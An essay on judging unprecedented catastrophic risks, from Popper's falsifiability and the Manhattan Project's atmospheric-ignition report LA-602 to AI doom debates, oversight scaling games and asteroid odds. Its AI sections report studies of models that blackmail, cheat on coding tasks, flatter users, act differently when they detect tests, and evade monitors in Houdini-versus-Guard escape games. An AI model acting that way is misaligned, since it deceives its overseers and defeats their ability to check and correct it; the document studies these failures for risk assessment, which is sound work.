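# Alternatives to falsificationism for assessing unprecedented catastrophic risks such as advanced AI

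## Falsifiability and risks that allow no second chance

Falsificationism is the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by making falsifiable claims and then trying to refute them. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it, while "It will rain here tomorrow or it won't" is unfalsifiable because it holds whatever the weather. Popper set out this criterion in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) to distinguish empirical science from other kinds of inquiry. He never offered it as a measure of how likely a claim is to be true, which people arguing about AI often forget.

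The falsifiability criterion is hard to apply to unprecedented risks, which are risks of events that have never happened and so have no past frequency to count. The worst of these events would be existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. During the Second World War, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Many researchers now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control and kill everyone. In such cases the decisive test is the catastrophe itself, and no one would survive to learn the result. People who have to decide anyway use other methods: worst-case calculations, estimates from records and expert judgement, and rules for acting without trustworthy probabilities, such as those known as the precautionary principle, which allow or require protective action before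 science has established harm.

### Testable in principle

One claim about advanced AI is that a system far more capable than people, built with present methods, would kill everyone. Strictly speaking, this is falsifiable, because it would be shown false if somebody built the system and people were still alive long afterwards. But nobody can responsibly run that experiment, which makes the claim hard to check without making it empty or false.

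Most serious versions of the worry are also claims about probability, which cannot be strictly falsified. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about one in ten, and neither survival nor disaster would contradict that figure. Popper conceded that a probability statement, taken strictly, rules out no observation. As a remedy, he proposed a methodological rule that treats an extremely improbable run of results as a refutation. The rule works for a coin that can be tossed a thousand times, but humanity will go through the next century only once, so there will be no run of results against which to test Ord's estimate.

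A single outcome can still shift a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability given the available evidence. Suppose an observer finds two forecasters equally credible, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, so the observer should now favour the first only slightly, by roughly 52 to 48. If the second forecaster had instead said 99%, survival would favour the 1% forecaster by 99 to 1. Survival is therefore much stronger evidence against confident predictions of catastrophe than against moderate ones, but it comes too late to inform decisions about the risk.

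### The charge from Mechanize

Critics have used these difficulties to argue against concern about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that fears of AI destroying humanity are not a legitimate scientific concern, because claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. But a claim can fall outside science by Popper's criterion and still deserve worry, much as a person can reasonably fear a burglary that no theory predicts. Scholarly statements of the sceptical position are rare, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes, and most of the argument has taken place in the popular media.

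Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give a more careful version in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating human jobs with AI. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems preferences alien to ours, and that once such systems become more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

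Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence, though they write that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. A theory about how training shapes AI ought to imply something about the systems that training has already produced. If it implies things only about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". This standard seems fair, since an engineer who warns that a bridge will fall under forty tonnes should also be able to say what ten tonnes will do to it.

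Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix offers six lines of evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok's antisemitic outbursts and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. They present the list as what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues respond that blackmail, cheating, bigotry and flattery are all thoroughly human, so the list favours a theory of "human drives" instead. But neither side had specified beforehand how alien blackmail would differ from human blackmail. Both theories can accommodate almost any misconduct, so the list does little to decide between them.

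The critique is also partly inconsistent. Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also hold that ordinary experience counts against it, because millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting murder. If that experience is evidence against the theory, the theory can be tested. Their complaint still has force where it concerns the conduct of the theory's proponents. The critics argue that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily companies could make them friendly, and then declared each surprise compatible with what they had always thought. Popper made the same complaint about Marxists. He argued that their theory of history had made testable predictions, and that when these failed, its followers reinterpreted the theory and the evidence until the two agreed. Writing predictions down in advance would address the problem,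 and pessimists who decline to do so have no good answer to this part of the critique.

Another of the essay's arguments is weaker. Barnett and colleagues observe that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be a poisoner, yet nobody should think so without specific evidence. That is true, but people know a lot about coworkers. They have met hundreds, they share a biology with them, and office poisonings are very rare. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could overpower their makers, and a company has trained the friendly chatbot to seem friendly. Its friendliness is still some evidence, but how much depends on what else could have produced it.

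### One try

The dispute centres on Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for discounting today's evidence. They argue that an AI is at first too weak to kill us or to resist changes to its goals, but that past a certain point it must never try, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, yet the methods have to work after it on the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Cars, aircraft and electricity became safer as people used them and fixed the faults they found. Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and correct them. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and that OpenAI achieved this by patching faults over successive versions, without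 any grand solution.

Gradual progress reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some system will still be the first that could win if it turned on people, and no earlier test can have reproduced that condition exactly. Gradual progress shortens the extrapolation, because the previous system will have been almost as capable. Whether that is enough depends on what drives the behaviour. If bad tendencies grow in step with capability, the last safe system will display them in a milder form. If a system behaves well only for as long as misbehaving would fail, a small gain in capability could bring a large change in conduct, with little warning. Counting past successes doesn't settle which of these is the case.

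In Yudkowsky's parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, the spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme dismisses abstract theorising because every investor so far has received 144% of their money back within two years. The record is accurate, but projecting it forward requires a theory about where the money comes from. The argument that AI will stay safe because it has been safe so far also relies on a theory, and that theory is just as untested under the conditions that matter. When optimists and pessimists expect the same observations up to the critical moment, those observations cannot favour either side.

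Critics can reasonably reply that the two camps often differ in how strongly they expect the same observations. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory of controllable AI gave a probability of 0.9 to models becoming more obedient over the last few generations, while a looser pessimistic theory gave 0.5 to that and 0.5 to the opposite. Greater obedience would then shift the odds by 1.8 to 1 towards the optimists. A theory compatible with many outcomes gains little support when one of them occurs, but it also loses little, so a person who began with 10% credence in the pessimistic theory would still have about 6%. The charge of unfalsifiability is more damaging to very high confidence in doom. Anyone who claims 99% confidence needs to explain where that precision comes from, and a model of intelligence good enough to justify it ought to yield some sharp predictions before any catastrophe.

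### What present models can test

Some such predictions now exist. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described how people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to erode, then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. The finding concerns monitorability, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. Although it doesn't show that any model has hostile aims, it shows that people worried about AI can make forecasts about existing systems and then check them, as Barnett and colleagues asked.

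Researchers can also measure how often present models cheat or ignore a restriction under given conditions, but they cannot use these models to observe what a system would do if it could defeat its overseers and knew that it could. Evaluation awareness, the ability of an AI system to recognise a test, makes it harder to predict that behaviour from test results. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI work. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that such awareness increasingly affects tests for deception, the trait for which a false pass would matter most.

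A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on that knowledge. In its own audit, Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

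Experiments on that question have produced conflicting results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, raising them if the description was correct and lowering them if it was wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple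 of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Testers could correct for the bias if it always ran in the same direction, but it apparently varies with the model and with what the model infers about the test's purpose. A clean result can therefore mean that the model tends to behave well or only that it correctly inferred what the test was for, and a bad result may overstate the danger in real use.

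### Accepting a claim and acting on it

Much of the quarrel assumes that people must first establish the danger and only then respond to it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives a reason to doubt that order. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, the argument runs, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, people rightly want a high degree of confidence. For a batch of belt buckles, much less will do. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form. (Their surviving calculation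 on the atmosphere is the Los Alamos report LA-602.)

An obvious objection is that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others, without accepting any hypothesis. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, but this seems more like a technicality than an answer. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's critics had a point, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

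For unprecedented risks the useful part of the argument survives the objection. Belief should follow the evidence, and the stakes should decide what to do at a given level of belief. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would certainly avert it. On average the precaution pays if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

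If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.5% is 99.5% confident that the loss won't happen, but should still pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Asking this person to prove the danger first mistakenly applies the standard for a scientific finding to a decision about buying insurance.

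The same formula also limits which precautions are justified. A precaution that averts only a tenth of the risk is justified only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%, and one that costs 50 and works perfectly is justified only if it exceeds 5%. Halting AI development would be a large sacrifice, since it would give up or delay whatever good the technology might do, and its effectiveness is open to dispute. The inequality also does not supply *p*. If people could simply assert a probability, a large enough imagined loss would justify any sacrifice. Barnett and colleagues could accept the arithmetic and reply that nobody has given them a reason to put *p* above the threshold.

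### Small reforms and late evidence

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means reform by small steps whose results people can observe and whose errors they can undo. Redesigning a whole society at once makes it impossible to tell which change caused which effect. Popper's method favours Barnett and colleagues, who want to release, observe and repair, only if mistakes remain correctable, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that they will. A permanent worldwide ban fits the method no better, since it would be a sweeping measure that leaves little room to discover that it was mistaken. Limited measures with a review date fit it best, provided that they are taken before mistakes become impossible to correct.

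That proviso about timing leads to the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI capabilities change quickly, while good evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait, they may have no protection when the harm comes. AISI's results weaken the case for waiting, because they suggest that the tools for answering some of the most important questions about AI behaviour are getting worse.

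## The atmospheric ignition calculation and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, tried to assess by calculation a danger that no small trial could rule out. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met a handful of theorists at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). They hoped that an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would produce enough heat to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion reaction set off more, fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere.

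Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to rule out the danger. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the physics and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he later told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller then put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and Bethe considered it closed well before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. On the day of the test, Enrico Fermi joked about the danger by taking bets on whether the air would catch fire.

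Still, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July their conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. (Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so the comparison suited him.)

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known calculation, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), in August 1946, after the Trinity test. Popular accounts often place it before the test, and Philip Ball's article in Nautilus does so by implication. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but we can't tell from LA-602 exactly what the physicists knew when they went ahead.

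### How LA-602 works

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei produce energy by fusing. The region loses energy mainly through electrons, which pick it up from the hot nuclei and emit it as X-rays when nuclei deflect them. These X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rates of energy production and loss over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor, which must be below 1 for ignition.

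They knew several of the quantities poorly, and their policy on doubtful points was "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei as the target area, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation, they used this area even at low energies, where electrical repulsion keeps nearly all nuclei apart. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when the two nuclei rearrange into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, although many reactions would release less.

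Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes the report's "disquieting" finding that the safety factor falls to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat the air to a few million degrees.

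A margin of 1.6 would be alarming by itself, but the bomb would also have to heat enough air. The fast helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose too much of it. A sphere of air with that radius contains roughly 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, for a total of about 18,000 megatons of TNT, not counting the electrons. The Trinity bomb released 0.02 megatons, and the largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet device tested in 1961, released 50. The three physicists also estimated that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in the required way.

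Bigger bombs would face a further obstacle, because in a large enough fireball the X-rays collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. With this effect included, a chain reaction in air is "impossible" according to the abstract, which is reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. A few lines earlier, the wording is only that one is not "likely".

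On the last page, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded. They allowed a distant possibility that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking, they considered further work "highly desirable".

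Other physicists did that work. In the 1950s Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, without being told the purpose of the measurement. The probability they measured was lower than the one in LA-602. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains. The worst-case method had given the right answer in 1946, and its exaggerated assumptions had left a margin for what its users did not know.

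### Three in a million, or impossible

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton described the prospect as "the ultimate catastrophe" and recalled setting a limit on the acceptable risk. Accounts of the number differ by a factor of about ninety. Nautilus gives a threshold of three in a million, and Horgan gives a calculated chance "slightly less" than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

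Bethe rejected all such numbers. He said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Ball adds that many of Compton's remarks in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which is a reason to doubt the interview itself.

Bethe's position is sounder as physics. LA-602 uses a safety factor of 1.6 to measure how far losses exceed gains, and no step in the calculation converts this into a probability of ignition, such as three in a million. But ignition is "impossible" only if the physics is right and the sums are correct. Someone deciding whether to explode the bomb would also want to know the probability that the physicists had made a mistake.

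### Argument error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, built a method around this gap. Argument error is the possibility that a risk assessment is unsound because its theory, model or calculation is wrong. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe occurs and *A* that the argument for safety is sound. The experts who write a safety report can estimate only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. The figure that matters for the decision is

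P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*),

where ¬*A* means that the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is then about 10⁻⁹, and the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had instead claimed that disaster was impossible, the same doubts about its argument would still give a total of one in a million.

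One flaw in a thousand arguments is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1–2% of administered drugs involve a dosing error.

An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his background theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity also heats the Earth. A model can leave out something that the theory covers. A calculation can also contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric. An argument is sound only if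 it avoids all three kinds of error, so P(*A*) is the product of the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. With chances of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, P(*A*) is 98.8%, which leaves a 1.2% chance of error.

The hardest quantity to estimate is P(*X*|¬*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. A flaw in the argument doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, just as most bridges would stand even if the proof of their stability contained a mistake. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give this probability. Their formula can therefore show where a tiny reported risk can't be taken at face value, but it can't supply a better estimate on its own.

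### Castle Bravo and the colliders

The weapons laboratory that produced LA-602 later made a serious mistake about fusion. On 1 March 1954 it tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb whose fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. Lithium-7 supplied more of the energy than lithium-6 did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The theory was adequate, but the model had left out an important reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

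Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Bravo designers had spent longer on predicting the yield than the wartime physicists had on ignition, and knew more about fusion. He therefore hesitates to credit the wartime physicists with managing the risk successfully. The comparison is a fair warning about experts, but the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo designers wanted the most accurate yield estimate possible, so an omission could make it too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a bound, so they erred towards danger in every doubtful assumption. A threefold error in the fusion rate would have wiped out the 1.6 margin, but it would have made little difference where the energy fell short by a factor of several hundred thousand.

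The same problem arose with particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State, a panel of physicists examined whether its collisions might create black holes, destabilise the vacuum or produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into the same kind of matter (*Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*, Physics Today, 2000). The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar and more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars.

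A key analysis put the chance of RHIC producing a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument overlooked an observation selection effect, since nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held.

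Ord and colleagues asked how reliable a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would have to be. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth had to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no grounds for that confidence without a further argument. A critic could reply that planet-destroying black holes seemed unlikely before anyone wrote a safety report, so the chance of disaster given a flaw may already be below 0.15%. The formula identifies this probability as the point of disagreement but cannot determine its value.

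### Pencils, second arguments and red teams

Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every action, even though no argument for safety is ever certain. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say no plausible mechanism connects the two. The world therefore seems just as likely to end because somebody did *not* drop a pencil, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it depends heavily on a prior judgement about which mechanisms are plausible, and in the harder cases that judgement is in dispute.

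They also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion is right. The remaining 10% chance that their estimate of one in a million is right still contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by another route lowers the chance that the conclusion rests entirely on flawed reasoning. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Arguments are rarely fully independent, because experts share theories and training. If the second argument is flawed in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

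The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano layered the safety arguments in their 2008 study of collider black holes, so that each matters only if the previous one fails. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, known physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have swallowed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe.

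People can also look for mistakes in a safety argument. The wartime ignition calculations had no outside reviewers, and the physicists who made them wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a red team to build the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group to analyse the problem from scratch. Publication helps outsiders find errors, though it may also tempt institutions to reassure the public. Yudkowsky compared LA-602 with the RHIC review in June 2008, and a reader of *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* concluded that reality must come before public relations.

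### A Compton constant for AI

A similar calculation for AI would lack most of what made LA-602 possible. Konopinski and his colleagues could list the nuclei in the air and the reactions they could undergo. The size of a nucleus limited how often it could fuse, and conservation of energy limited what each reaction could release. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a highly capable AI system might escape control, or knows an upper limit on what it could do with a given amount of computing power. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that did not arise with nitrogen.

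A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to deploy. Researchers have sketched what one might look like, but nobody has yet demonstrated one for a powerful and possibly misaligned system kept in check by monitoring and restrictions, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The public instead gets personal judgements. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

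According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark called on AI companies in May 2025 to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'".

The term comes from his paper with Engels and colleagues, which also makes a start on the calculation. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to evade a "Guard". In one game the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another it role-plays an AI trying to escape from a company. They scored the players with Elo ratings, as in chess, under which a Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

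1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then measured how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. They used these trends to estimate how likely a chain of oversight is to succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each check.

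With an overall gap of 400 points in general ability and the best chain length, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding the hidden code and 9.4% for the escape scenario. The debate rate is barely above the 50% that a judge would score by tossing a coin.

Engels and colleagues propose that applying the same method to realistic settings would yield an estimate of the Compton constant. They also note that one success would not be enough if the risk recurred. With a 10% chance of losing control each year, the chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about 6.6 years.

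These games provide much weaker evidence than the calculation in LA-602. The models were deceptive because the researchers told them to be, pretending to escape is easier than escaping, and failures at successive links may not be independent. More fundamentally, the results are averages extrapolated along a trend, whereas the physicists calculated a limit that held even on their worst assumptions. The chance that the argument is wrong therefore matters much more. Suppose a future version put the Compton constant at 1%, and a reader was 70% confident that the model was adequate and would put the risk at 10% if it wasn't. The reader's total estimate would be 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, and 3 of those 3.7 percentage points would come from the reader's own judgement, which the calculation was supposed to replace.

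The correction also lowers very high estimates of risk, because doubt about an argument moves a reader's estimate towards what they would believe without it. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom, and a reader gives it an 80% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, the total falls to about 81%.

In the summer of 2026, the Trinity story became a point of dispute. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees about slowing automated AI development. Zhao said that Manhattan Project scientists had thought the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and had tested it anyway, and feared that rivalry with China would push AI developers to take similar risks. A rebuttal in August argued that the physicists had investigated the danger and dismissed it before the test, so they had not gone ahead believing they might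 destroy the planet.

The rebuttal is mostly right about the history, though it relies on a 1946 report to show what people knew in 1945, and its finding of a probability of zero "with reasonable certainty" leaves out the chance of error. Zhao's worry about rivalry does not depend on the gamble having been real. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and a few scientists on one side of a war judged in secret whether their own checking was good enough. Those scientists had a calculation to check, which AI developers who race ahead today would not have.

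## Estimating probabilities from asteroid records, survival and expert judgement

When physics sets no hard limit on a danger, people can still try to estimate how often it will happen, and this works best for asteroids. No impact in recorded history has ended a civilisation, though an asteroid about 10 km across probably killed off the dinosaurs. But small asteroids hit the Earth regularly and larger ones leave craters. Impacts become rarer with size in a predictable pattern, so astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands they have observed to the huge ones they haven't. They can also count the asteroids still in space and calculate their future paths.

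Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million asteroids, each about 140 metres across or larger, on orbits like those of the real population. Three hit the Earth in 150 simulated years, a chance of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per asteroid per year. Multiplying this by the estimated 22,800 real asteroids of this size gives one impact in about 11,000 years.

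Three hits is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate by a third. Still, published estimates made by quite different methods since 1941 mostly lie within a factor of ten of this one. If undiscovered asteroids were very different from known ones, new discoveries should have shifted the estimates more than they have. Nugent and colleagues make an exception for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers then knew only two. Long-period comets are also poorly mapped, and they can arrive three times as fast as a typical asteroid, giving them nine times the energy for the same mass.

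The effects of a very large impact are harder to estimate than its frequency. Researchers have to extrapolate from volcanic eruptions, nuclear tests and old craters. A 1997 review expressed the hope that no large impact would occur on Earth to correct their theories.

Telescope surveys can improve on a long-run average, because an asteroid with a known safe orbit no longer contributes to the risk. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered asteroids wider than 1 km, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 wider than 140 metres, with about 14,000 left to find. According to the European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025), none of the 40,000 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes is a cause for concern in the foreseeable future.

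### Why the odds for 2024 YR4 rose and collapsed

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. It was far too small to threaten civilisation, but it could have devastated the area it hit. Automated systems soon calculated a small chance that it would strike the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever given for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% after another night's observations, and to 0.004% within days.

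The asteroid had been on the same course throughout. A few weeks of observations fit many slightly different orbits, each putting the asteroid in a different place on the day of the possible impact. The impact probability is the share of those orbits on which the asteroid hits the Earth. Suppose, to simplify, that the possible positions form a line 1.27 million km long, all equally likely, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1% of the line. If better measurements shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.1%. If further measurements shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to almost zero.

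ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this rise and fall a well understood pattern. Even at the peak of 3.1%, the figure was most likely to fall to zero, so the miss doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A single outcome can't confirm or refute a forecast of this kind, but the method behind it can be checked against other objects. In 2024, astronomers discovered four small objects and tracked them until impact, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026).

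The estimated chance of a collision with the Moon then also rose and fell. It grew from 0.8% to about 4% before the asteroid faded from view, and new observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out a collision. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 km, give or take 800 km, and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

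### Two hundred thousand years of survival

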